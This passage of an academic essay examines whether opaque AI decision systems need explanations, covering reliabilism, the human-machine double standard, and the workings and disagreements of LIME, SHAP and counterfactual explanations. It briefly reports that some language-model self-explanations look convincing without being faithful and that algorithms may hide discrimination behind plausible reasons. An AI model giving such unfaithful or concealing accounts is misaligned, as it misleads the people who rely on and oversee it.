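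Durán and Jongsma also doubt that transparency could provide the justification. If a second algorithm produces a heatmap of what mattered to the first, the staff need a reason to believe the heatmap, and using a third algorithm to check it would lead to the same problem. Buijsman replies that this regress need not start, because the methods that produce explanations are often not opaque themselves, and some of their results are correct as far as they go. For example, if an explanation says that a certain change in the input reverses the output, one can make the change and confirm it. Durán and Jongsma do accept that transparency can contribute to trust, as one sign of reliability among others.

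They take four such signs from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek on computer simulations. Developers verify a system by comparing its solutions with known ones, and validate it by comparing its results with experimental data. They analyse its robustness to see whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a poor simplification. They consider how similar methods have performed in the past. They also rely on experts, who choose the data, judge the results and know the conditions in which the system will be used. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency: computational reliabilism as an externalist epistemology of algorithms*, adds that a reliable algorithm should draw on established scientific knowledge and that its outputs should survive debate among scientists.

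These requirements matter because a system can do very well on a test and still deserve no trust. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means it would correctly rank a random pair of photographs, one from each group, about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took to show that the original result was not due to overfitting. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

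Durán holds that the network's output doesn't justify believing that someone is a criminal, however high the score. Who counts as a criminal depends on the law and on disputed ideas about the social and psychological causes of crime. The network used none of this. It matched facial traits, such as the curvature of the mouth, to one of two labels, which Durán calls "just a bunch of data analysis".

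The verdict is surely right, but it is hard to reconcile with London's examples, because doctors had no good theory of how lithium worked either. Durán answers that a system without theoretical support can earn trust later, if the relevant scientists assess its outputs. If such a system proposed a drug for COVID-19, clinical trials could show that the drug worked. There is no comparable trial for the network that classifies faces, because more photographs with the same kind of label would only show whether it can predict whom the police and courts have treated as criminals.

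To reject the network, Durán also has to know what it relies on and judge that this is a bad reason for calling anyone a criminal. That knowledge is part of what people who ask for explanations want, though it isn't a full explanation of the model. Durán doesn't say how to weigh the signs of reliability when they conflict, so two hospitals could examine the same evidence about dose-AI and reasonably disagree about whether to trust it.

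Even a justified belief in an algorithm's result does not settle what to do. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma point out that both groups could say they were putting safety first. They conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result, and that people must still deliberate about it.

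### Justification and discrimination without interpretability

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that interpretability is usually a means to some other end. In her view, people who call its absence "the black box problem" mistake one possible solution for the problem itself. She proposes asking directly how to achieve each end.

One purpose of explanation is justification, since a doctor or loan officer should not act on an output without grounds for believing it. Krishnan answers, as Durán and Jongsma do, that a sufficiently reliable process provides those grounds. Such reliability justifies the loan officer's belief that an applicant will probably default, but it does not give the applicant normative reasons for the refusal. Muralidharan and Savulescu wanted to provide those reasons, which are justification in a different sense.

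Another goal is to prevent discrimination. According to Buijsman, she argues that developers can identify bias from the distribution of outcomes alone and reduce it with techniques that do not require an interpretable model. If a cancer test misses 5% of tumours in white patients and 15% in black patients, a table of results will show the disparity, which a description of the model might not reveal. Zhou and Joachims's simulation supports her argument, since their auditors could expose the racist decisions from case records alone.

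The method is less reliable when the institution never learns the right answer. A hospital eventually finds out which patients had cancer, but a bank does not find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The bank can compare refusal rates between groups, but a difference does not show which refusals were mistaken. Auditors also have to choose the right outcome to measure, which was crucial for the health care algorithm that predicted spending. Still, reading the model would not have supplied the missing information in either case. Krishnan seems to be right that most discrimination can be detected without interpretability.

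### Reasons that a system does not have

Whereas Krishnan looks for other ways to achieve what people want from explanations, Taylor argues that people often want something an automated system cannot provide. Suppose a bank rejects a mortgage application and says that the applicant's lack of a long loan history made the difference. She may still wonder why loan history mattered. A long history might show that someone uses credit responsibly, or it might merely correlate with being well off, in which case relying on it seems less fair and could entrench inequality. To know which it is, she needs the reason for using loan history.

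It is unclear whether an automated system has such reasons. Taylor compares asking one for reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on her. One could ask the company instead, but companies often hide their reasons. Even the factors that made a difference may be impossible to extract from a complex system. If institutions had to explain themselves this way, they would have to disclose far more than anyone ever demanded of bank managers. Taylor concludes that these obstacles seriously threaten the idea of a right to explanation.

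She recommends judging automated decisions by what they do to people. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which concerns what women face rather than what is in the minds of people who mistreat them. Similarly, if a lending system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object to it, even before anyone knows why it does so.

This is a good reason not to make critics wait for an explanation, but a weaker reason to give up on explanations, because some of the obstacles can be removed. No technique can find reasons in a system that has none, but a company can be ordered to disclose reasons it keeps secret. Someone at the bank chose to include loan history, or at least chose what the system should predict and which data to train it on, and that person can say why. Pamuk's system-level justification requires this kind of explanation. Taylor herself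 says it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can promote fairness and protect autonomy. With only statistics about a lender's decisions, the mortgage applicant would be as unable to plan as the student facing GOV-1.

### An accurate model in a less accurate institution

So far, the defenders of reliability have mostly assumed that a more accurate model leads to better decisions. Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that decisions should be judged by their outcomes. He compares this position to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, on which a criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. But an AI system is usually only one part of a procedure. A person reads its output and decides what to do, and Buijsman cites experiments in which people ignored the output when it was right and followed it when it was wrong.

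A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let *a* be the probability that the model is right, *r* the probability that the person decides correctly when it is right, and *w* the probability that she decides correctly when it is wrong. The accuracy of the final decisions is then

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*.

Suppose an opaque model is right 95% of the time, but the doctor follows only 85% of its correct outputs and catches only 20% of its mistakes. Her decisions will be correct in about 82% of cases (0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.2). With a model that is right only 90% of the time, but whose reasoning she can check, she might follow 95% of the correct outputs and catch half of the mistakes, making her correct in about 91% of cases. These figures are invented, and whether explanations help doctors follow correct outputs and catch mistakes is an empirical question. But the example shows that two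 systems cannot be ranked by the model's accuracy alone.

A determined reliabilist could draw the opposite conclusion. If the doctor makes the decisions worse, the hospital could remove her and get 95%. Buijsman's second argument is harder to avoid, because it concerns what happens after a mistake. Institutions improve partly because people contest decisions and somebody finds out what went wrong. Sometimes the outputs are enough to show this. When Tesla's software took the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway, anyone could guess that the moon's colour and shape had caused the error. Subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose, and a person who disputes the reasoning behind a decision, not just the data, has to know what that reasoning was. A system that starts out more accurate could therefore end up less accurate than one that people can correct.

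Buijsman does not claim that this always happens. He concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument against it. He also accepts that nobody can yet properly explain the most complex systems. He therefore defends a rule about how to use them.

### Explaining the decision without the model

On Buijsman's proposal, a human must be able to explain the final decision without referring to the opaque model. Institutions should avoid systems whose output has nearly the same content as the decision itself, such as a model that says "sepsis" to a doctor who must decide whether the patient has sepsis. He gives three examples of better arrangements:

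- One system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would do most to reduce uncertainty about sepsis. The doctor orders the tests and bases her diagnosis on the results.
- In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either suspected cancer, the woman went for further tests. This saved work and detected more cancers.
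- A health insurer automatically pays claims that receive a high enough score. An employee examines the others without AI assistance, as complicated cases that need human attention.

The sepsis system fits the proposal best. The doctor can explain her diagnosis with test results she knows how to interpret. She might have to mention the system only if a patient asked why nobody had run some other test.

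In the screening study, some women presumably went for further tests only because the AI system had flagged their images. The radiologist had seen nothing suspicious and could not explain the referral to them. Buijsman acknowledges that this referral is a high-stakes decision, because false alarms can have serious consequences, but he points out that the eventual diagnosis does not depend on the system. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the rule applies to the diagnosis, while the hospital justifies the referral by the system's reliability.

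The insurer faces a similar question about which claims get examined. Two customers might submit equally doubtful claims, and the system might pay one automatically and send the other to an employee, who gives good reasons for refusing it. The second customer can learn why her claim failed, but not why the first claim went unexamined, because the insurer can't explain the score behind that decision. Buijsman would let reliability justify the automatic payments, and few people will complain about them because they benefit those who receive them. But the arrangement works only if the insurer also checks whether the system treats similar claims alike.

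The proposal is therefore workable where a person can reach a well-founded decision by other means and the institution is willing to pay for that. It also matters that the insurer's employee does not use the system, because someone who sees the output first can easily find reasons for it afterwards, as the banker did with Sam's loan. The rule is least attractive where a model detects something in a scan that no doctor can see and no other test can confirm. The hospital would then have to ignore the finding or abandon the rule. London's argument is strongest here, and Buijsman's own concession seems to allow the hospital to use the model if patients do better as a result.

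### What the average leaves out

Evidence of reliability comes from particular people in a particular setting. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the American market. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgement of local doctors. Durán takes this as a sign that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. Watson's good record in America could not show that its recommendations were right in the other two countries, although the disagreement with local doctors does not prove them wrong.

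A system's outputs can become less trustworthy even if the model works as well as before. Suppose a test detects 90% of people with a disease and correctly clears 95% of people without it. In a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, two-thirds of positive results will be correct. If a health service uses the same test to screen a population where 1% have the disease, only about 15% of positive results will be correct. Staff who remember that the test was "95% accurate" may badly overestimate how likely a positive result is to be correct.

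London's remedy is to test systems on several populations and keep monitoring them. That will often work if there are enough cases and someone eventually learns the right answers. Understanding the model can help earlier, because staff who know what it relies on can ask whether it is also reliable in their own hospital. This is one reason Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it may prevent a model from generalising.

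For rare conditions, there may never be enough cases to test a system's reliability. If 20 of 10,000 patients in a trial have an unusual form of a disease, a system could misdiagnose all of them and lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Reporting results for those 20 separately would reveal the failure, but 20 cases are too few to show that a system is safe for such patients. Even if it diagnosed all 20 correctly, its true error rate for them could plausibly be as high as 14%, because a system with that error rate would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 20 cases.

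An individual can also be an exception for reasons that no trial would reveal. Imagine that a nurse enters a patient's weight in pounds and dose-AI reads it as kilograms. An excellent record with correctly entered weights is no reason to trust this dose. The doctor can catch the error without understanding the model if she can see the inputs and compare them with the patient. But if the data are correct and the model handles an unusual combination of them badly, the inputs will look fine. The doctor will then need either some account of how they led to the dose or enough knowledge to work out a suitable dose herself.

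## Whether machines are held to a higher standard than people

A doctor who works out a dose without a machine may not be able to say exactly how she reached it. We let her decide anyway if she can give sensible reasons, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) develop this complaint into an argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. One of their targets is a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which held that nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this delays the use of neural networks.

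### The argument from parity

Zerilli and colleagues think human decision-makers could not meet this demand. A loan officer may form an opinion of an applicant in the first few seconds, partly from his clothes. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search for a precedent to support it. Even if she states how much weight she gave each factor when sentencing someone, she can't say what made her weigh them that way. Appeals often don't help, because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable.

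We accept such reasons because they serve our purposes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that behaviour can be explained by physics, by design, or by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, we want to hear that she is saving for a house, and a record of her brain activity would be no use. Zerilli and colleagues want comparable explanations of machine decisions, such as which factors counted and how much. For example, a car insurer could tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation and object only to demands for a model's inner workings. They think the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who or what decides, though they would probably allow a stricter one for machines that became far more accurate and less discriminatory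 than people.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to demand that it be more transparent. Whether the first premise is true is partly a question for psychologists.

### Whether people know their own reasons

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what determines their choices and explain them afterwards by inferring or inventing reasons. Later experiments on "choice blindness" seemed to confirm this. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think that algorithms trouble us more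 than judges or doctors do because we wrongly believe we understand how people decide (described in Young, 2022).

More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had 723 people choose 100 times between two homes to rent or two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them and whether they had used certain shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from their choices (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Around half of the participants in the home studies had relied on one attribute, which is easy to report, but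 the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% got it entirely right, compared with 17% expected by chance.

To test whether the participants had worked out their weights by watching themselves choose, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so the participants probably had some knowledge that an onlooker lacked. The results also surprised experts, since 147 decision scientists who were given a description of the home studies predicted an average correlation of only 0.44.

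The conditions favoured self-knowledge, however. The researchers set out the attributes in a table and told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they were choosing. Little was at stake, and nobody had a prejudice to hide. Participants' accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of the difference, so it would be hard to know which loan officers to believe.

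A high correlation can also hide the one omission that matters. Suppose a loan officer considers nine facts about applicants. He gives income a weight of 1, savings 0.8, repayment history 0.6 and being born in the country 0.4, and ignores the other five. If he reports every weight correctly except birthplace, which he claims to ignore, the correlation between his reported and actual weights is still about 0.95.

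In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues gave a similar test to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They trained the models to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each of whom gave randomly assigned weights to the factors in a choice, so the models could not infer the weights from common sense. When asked, the models stated weights that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with those estimated from their choices. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison with people, but the results suggest that some machines can also report what influences their choices. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at identifying changes to a text that would reverse their own decisions. It also found that some prompts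 make these explanations look more convincing without making them more faithful.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that people cannot fully explain their decisions, but they probably underestimate how well people understand their own deliberate choices between clearly described options. This does not establish how well a loan officer can judge the influence of an applicant's accent or clothes on the decision.

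### Living up to a stated reason

A reason can also become accurate after someone gives it. Peters argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people who state a reason commit themselves to acting on it. If a manager says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone equally inexperienced, her colleagues will criticise her. To avoid this, she has to make her later decisions fit what she said. Peters cites the experiments on choice blindness as support. When participants later saw the same two faces, they tended to choose the one they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. In another experiment, people who had unknowingly defended the opposite of their own view on a policy often still held the new view a week later.

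A post hoc explanation does not change the model it describes. Suppose a system predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity, and a second system attributes those predictions to age because age and ethnicity are correlated. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. People may still trust it because it sounds like a reason from someone who intends to stick to it.

This difference is real, but it helps later applicants more than the one who asked. If a manager rejects a woman because she was born abroad, tells her that she lacked experience, and then requires experience of everyone after her, his statement becomes a good guide to his future decisions even though it was false about hers. Peters also infers that people mostly live up to the reasons they give, since complaints about inconsistency are rare, but rejected applicants seldom see enough of a manager's decisions to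 complain.

An institution could also make the commitment itself by publishing its criteria and reversing any output that conflicts with them. Someone would have to enforce this, or employees might approve contradictory reasons, as Sam's banker did.

### What designers can change

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard on the ground that people design algorithms. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed and killed 189 people after the software that adjusted the plane's angle repeatedly pushed its nose down. Investigators most needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. Saying, in Dennett's terms, that the software "believed" the nose was too high would leave this out. We sometimes need design explanations for people too, for example when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, but we know much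 less about the design of brains and cannot easily change it. Since we can choose how algorithms work, Günther and Kasirzadeh think we bear more responsibility for what they do. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar point from Carissa Véliz and colleagues, who reply to comparisons with aspirin that its mechanism is a natural fact, whereas "how algorithms work depends on us".

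The crash shows that investigators need to know about the design, but not that every passenger or loan applicant does. Engineers could also describe the fault in that crash in a sentence, whereas Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns systems whose internal features match nothing we could call a belief. A network that recognises dogs might depend on a quantity such as *x*₁⁷ · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅ / *x*₂³, where each *x* is the colour value of a pixel. They conclude that we can explain such a system only by its design. But most people who knew the formula still would not understand why the network missed a particular dog. The argument is a reason for developers to document and test their designs, and for the rest of us to doubt explanations that attribute familiar reasons to such a network. The argument is weaker for a lending model that uses income and debts, because at least its inputs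 are familiar.

Hill grants that people and machines may be equally transparent, but argues that human opacity is less dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly stable and uniform. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and serve different goals. Hill mentions the fear that such a system could destroy humanity in pursuit of some trivial goal. Hill's more ordinary example is that racist people tend to discriminate in predictable ways, whereas an algorithm may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. If the algorithm can also produce plausible reasons, the discrimination becomes harder to notice.

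Hill is rather generous to people, whose predictable prejudices have done enormous harm. The argument also applies less to a simple scoring model that a bank has used and checked for years than to a new system trained on data nobody has examined. It therefore supports closer scrutiny of unfamiliar systems more than a higher standard for machines in general.

### Scale, questions and repeated tests

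One argument for holding machines to a higher standard is that a single model can decide millions of cases. Zerilli and colleagues answer that some people have just as much influence, such as supreme court judges, whose rulings bind a whole country, and that greater influence simply means higher stakes. On this view, the same principle applies to people and machines, but its requirements can differ. A model that assesses every borrower in a country has to meet a stricter standard than an officer who assesses a few hundred.

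Scale also makes errors more uniform. Suppose each loan officer wrongly refuses 5% of sound borrowers. If three officers at different banks make their mistakes independently, all three will refuse only about one sound borrower in 8,000 (0.05³). If the three banks use the same model, with the same error rate, they will all refuse the same one in 20. Real officers share prejudices, so their errors are not fully independent, but an applicant has a better chance of a different answer from a second officer than from a second copy of the same model.

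People can also answer questions. An applicant can tell a loan officer that the default on her file belongs to somebody else, and he can reconsider on the spot. Even an officer who relies partly on intuition can listen to her, and so show the due consideration that Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) defend in *What we owe to decision-subjects*. But if she asks whether he would have lent to her if she had been native-born, he may sincerely give the wrong answer. If a model made the decision, the bank can check by changing her birthplace and running the application again.

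It can do the same with 10,000 applications. An officer would get tired, notice the repetition and perhaps behave better when watched. We would also hesitate to test a judge so intrusively because people, unlike models, have a right to privacy.

A human recruiter who is asked to reconsider a candidate would remember her first answer and might defend it, but a model can be asked the same question afresh with one fact changed. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, used this method to test the reasons that small language models gave for rejecting an option. In one case, a model ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model chose that film, but an unrelated sentence of similar length made no difference. In one run of 387 cases, adding the missing fact changed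 the choice significantly more often than adding an unrelated sentence did. A run with other models did not confirm this, so the stated reasons were at best a partial guide. But when Rastogi repeated the questions unchanged, the models gave the same answer in all 1,264 cases across three runs, so any difference could be attributed to the added sentence.

### Whether people should explain more

Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen also reject a special standard for machines, but they do so to defend a general moral right to explanation. They point out that no decision is purely automated, because people choose the data and the thresholds and decide to use the system. They also doubt that it matters much whether a person or a machine contributed more to a decision. If an overworked doctor tells a patient by phone that he has heart problems and needs surgery, without explaining further, the patient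 has the same complaint as if a computer had sent the message.

Jongepier and Keymolen base the right to an explanation on *deliberative agency*, the ability to form judgements and plans for one's own reasons and act on them. People have this right if lacking an explanation would undermine their agency in matters important to their identity or way of life, and if a person or institution has the relevant knowledge or is responsible for providing it. Nobody owes us an explanation of everything physicists don't know about the Higgs particle. A patient who isn't told her chances of recovery before surgery loses much more than a driver who isn't told about a blocked roundabout. The patient needs reasons she can assess and contest, not a technical account of how the system works. Jongepier and Keymolen compare withholding such reasons to lying, which also prevents people from properly choosing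 what they do.

The limits they set are not always clear, since they write that we have a right to know why a friend is late, which does not seem central to anyone's way of life. But they show that treating people and machines alike does not settle how much either should explain. Zerilli and colleagues use the reasons we accept from people as the standard, but we may accept too little. They themselves cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue when she added "because I have to make copies", which is hardly a reason.

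The parity argument succeeds against the House of Lords committee if "full" means a complete account of what caused a decision, since judges and doctors could not provide one either. But it does not show that a plausible reason from a machine is enough just because we accept one from a person. When the stakes are high, we often want a second opinion or a right of appeal even when a person has given reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh also note that we should by default make decisions as transparent as we reasonably can, and some tests that are impractical with employees are easy to run on a model. A woman who is refused a loan has an equally strong claim to the bank's reasons whether an officer or a model assessed her. But if a model assessed her, the bank can also check whether her birthplace made a difference, and it has little excuse for not doing so.

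## Whether current methods can give true explanations

Running a model again with a different birthplace tests only that one fact. A lender may hold dozens of facts about each applicant, and rejected applicants usually want to know which mattered most. The best-known methods for finding out are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. All three can work by feeding a model different inputs and recording its outputs, so the lender can use them even if nobody understands how the model works.

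It is easiest to see what they do with a model that needs no explaining. Suppose a bank calculates

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt,

with both amounts in thousands, and lends to anyone who scores at least 42. A woman with an income of 30 and debts of 10 scores 30, so the bank turns her down.

### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The method generates many altered copies of an application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features. Copies that resemble the original count for more. The features with the largest weights are the explanation. More exactly, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

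*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + Ω(*g*).

Here *f* is the original model, *π* measures how close each copy is to the real application, *L* measures how badly *g* reproduces *f*'s outputs nearby, and Ω penalises complexity. A common choice for *π* is exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the real application and *σ* sets the size of the neighbourhood.

Applied to the raw numbers in the bank's formula, LIME should correctly find weights of about 2 for income and −3 for debt. The size of the neighbourhood matters when the model isn't a straight line. Suppose the bank ignores any income above 35. If the copies have incomes of 25, 30 and 35, income contributes 50, 60 and 70 points, and the fitted line rises by 2 points per thousand. If they have incomes of 20, 30 and 40, it contributes 40, 60 and 70 points, and the fitted line rises by only 1.5 per thousand when the copies are weighted equally.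 The first line accurately describes what a small raise would do for the applicant, and the second roughly describes the effect of larger changes.

Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that an explanation should match the model near the case in question. They concede that if the model is highly nonlinear even there, a weighted sum may not explain it faithfully, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. Because LIME picks its copies at random, two runs on the same case can give different answers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

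### SHAP: credit shared among the inputs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from a comparison. It takes a baseline score, the one the model would be expected to give without any information about this applicant, and divides the difference between that score and hers among her inputs. To do so it uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. They divide the proceeds of a joint project by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could have joined. With *M* inputs, the share of input *i* is

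*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only the inputs in *S* are known.

For a weighted sum with independent inputs, each input's share simplifies to its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value. The table shows these shares for two baselines.

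| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Share of income | Share of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 8 | 56 | −20 | −6 |
| Income 30, debt 4 | 48 | 0 | −18 |

The first baseline might describe the average successful applicant. When the woman is compared with it, her low income is the main reason for her score. The second might describe the average successful applicant with the same income as hers. When she is compared with that one, her income plays no part and her debts account for the whole difference. Both rows are correct, but the formula doesn't determine which baseline to use, so it doesn't determine the main reason for her score.

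Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only shares that satisfy three conditions. The shares must add up to the full difference, a missing input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs. But the proof applies to a baseline that has already been chosen, so it gives no reason to prefer one row of the table over the other.

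Banks faced the same choice of comparison group long before SHAP. American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing an applicant. Official guidance first published in 1985 suggests looking for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either those who only just passed or applicants as a whole. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) discusses this guidance. A bank following the guidance could give different principal reasons for the same refusal, depending on which group it chose.

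When inputs work together, the effect credited to each can depend on the order in which they are changed. Suppose the bank subtracts another 10 points from anyone who has both an income below 35 and debts above 9. The woman now scores 20, which is 36 points below the first baseline. If income is changed first, it accounts for 20 points and debt for 16. If debt is changed first, it accounts for 6 points and income for 30. SHAP averages the two orders and reports −25 for income and −11 for debt, which splits the extra penalty equally. This convention is reasonable, but neither input would have triggered the penalty alone.

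The results can be more misleading when inputs are correlated. For example, a bank's model might score applicants at twice their income and ignore their postcode. The baseline income is 40, and one applicant earns 30, as does everyone else in her postcode. One version of SHAP varies each input independently and assigns −20 to income and 0 to the postcode. Another accounts for correlations between inputs. Since her income can be inferred from her postcode, this version assigns −10 to each, although the model never used the postcode. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in the second way, but they also describe shortcuts that assume independent inputs and so produce the first. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that "the" Shapley value of a feature is not a definite quantity unless the version is specified. A critic looking for discrimination would need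 to know which version was used before accusing the bank of using postcodes.

### Counterfactuals: the nearest application that would have succeeded

A counterfactual explanation avoids the problem of sharing credit, because it only states what would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines it as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible, so the bank would search all the inputs that score at least 42 for the one nearest to the actual application. The woman needed 12 more points, so she would have got the loan with an income of 36 or debts of 6.

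These statements are the easiest of the three kinds to verify, since anyone with access to the model can enter the new figures and see the result. Wachter and colleagues want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time.

The nearest change again depends on a choice, this time of how to measure distance. Earning 6,000 more is hard to compare with owing 4,000 less, so programs usually divide each change by how much that input typically varies in the training data. If incomes vary by 12,000 and debts by 4,000, the distances are 0.5 and 1, and the bank will tell her to earn more. If another lender uses the same formula but its customers' incomes vary by 6,000 and debts by 8,000, the distances are 1 and 0.5, and it will tell her to pay off debts. Neither calculation includes how hard each change would be for her. Wachter and colleagues recommend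 giving people several counterfactuals for this reason.

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that such advice relies on. One is that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. But one action often changes several features. Someone who moves to a better-paid job also shortens her time with her current employer, which may lower her score. Or suppose the woman borrows 4,000 for a car she needs for a job that pays 36. Her debts rise to 14, so her score stays at 30. The explanation was true, because it included the condition that everything else stay the same, but it did not help her.

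A second assumption is that the training data provide a suitable scale for comparing changes, but the example of the two lenders above makes this doubtful. A third is that a person can treat the loan separately from the rest of her life. If the advice is to stay longer in her present job, she might have to turn down one with better health insurance. The fourth is that the model is stable, gives a simple yes or no, and always responds to a change in the same direction. A real model might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have spent five or more, so an applicant who stayed slightly longer than advised could end up worse off. Lenders also retrain their models, so the required income may change before she reaches it. Wachter and colleagues therefore want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise the lender must keep.

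A lender could give an applicant better advice if it knew more about her health, family and plans, but then she would have to give up privacy to receive help that was supposed to increase her autonomy. Because the lender also sets the interest rate, it could choose to tell her how to qualify for the loan that earns the lender the most. This supports Pamuk's objection that whoever selects the advice gains power over the person who follows it.

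A true counterfactual can also hide the most important fact about a decision. Suppose the bank adds 12 points for anyone born in the country, and the woman was born abroad. Her score is still 30, but someone born in the country with the same income and debts would have scored 42 and received the loan. Programs that look for changes people can make will leave out her birthplace and suggest only higher income or lower debt. Barocas and colleagues warn that people may then believe their own choices led to a refusal that actually depended on something like race.

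### When explanations of the same prediction conflict

The choices built into these methods are also a practical problem. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

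Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several kinds of model. One was a neural network trained to reproduce the risk labels that COMPAS had assigned to defendants. It had only seven inputs, but 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked those inputs in partly opposite orders. With a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs placed less than a tenth of the top words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the same patches of each picture with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that worked pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001. In 86% of responses, practitioners shown conflicting explanations indicated that they chose by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

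The problem persists in later work. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two ways of calculating SHAP on records of German borrowers. The methods gave similar results for some features, such as the size and length of the loan, but sometimes disagreed on the direction or strength of an effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping exact ages into bands before running the explanation, without changing the model. Depending on the set-up, the SHAP explanation changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same in 45% to 94% of cases. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8%. When the researchers repeated the same explanation, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. In four of the six set-ups, the age bands affected LIME no more than its random variation between repeats.

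Conflicting explanations need not be false, as the two rows of the table show. Grouping ages amounts to running SHAP on a slightly different person with a slightly different baseline, so one should expect a different result. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method of this kind depends on assumptions, and that depending on a baseline is a fault only if researchers hide it or present their result as the only correct one. They propose a ten-item checklist of what researchers should disclose.

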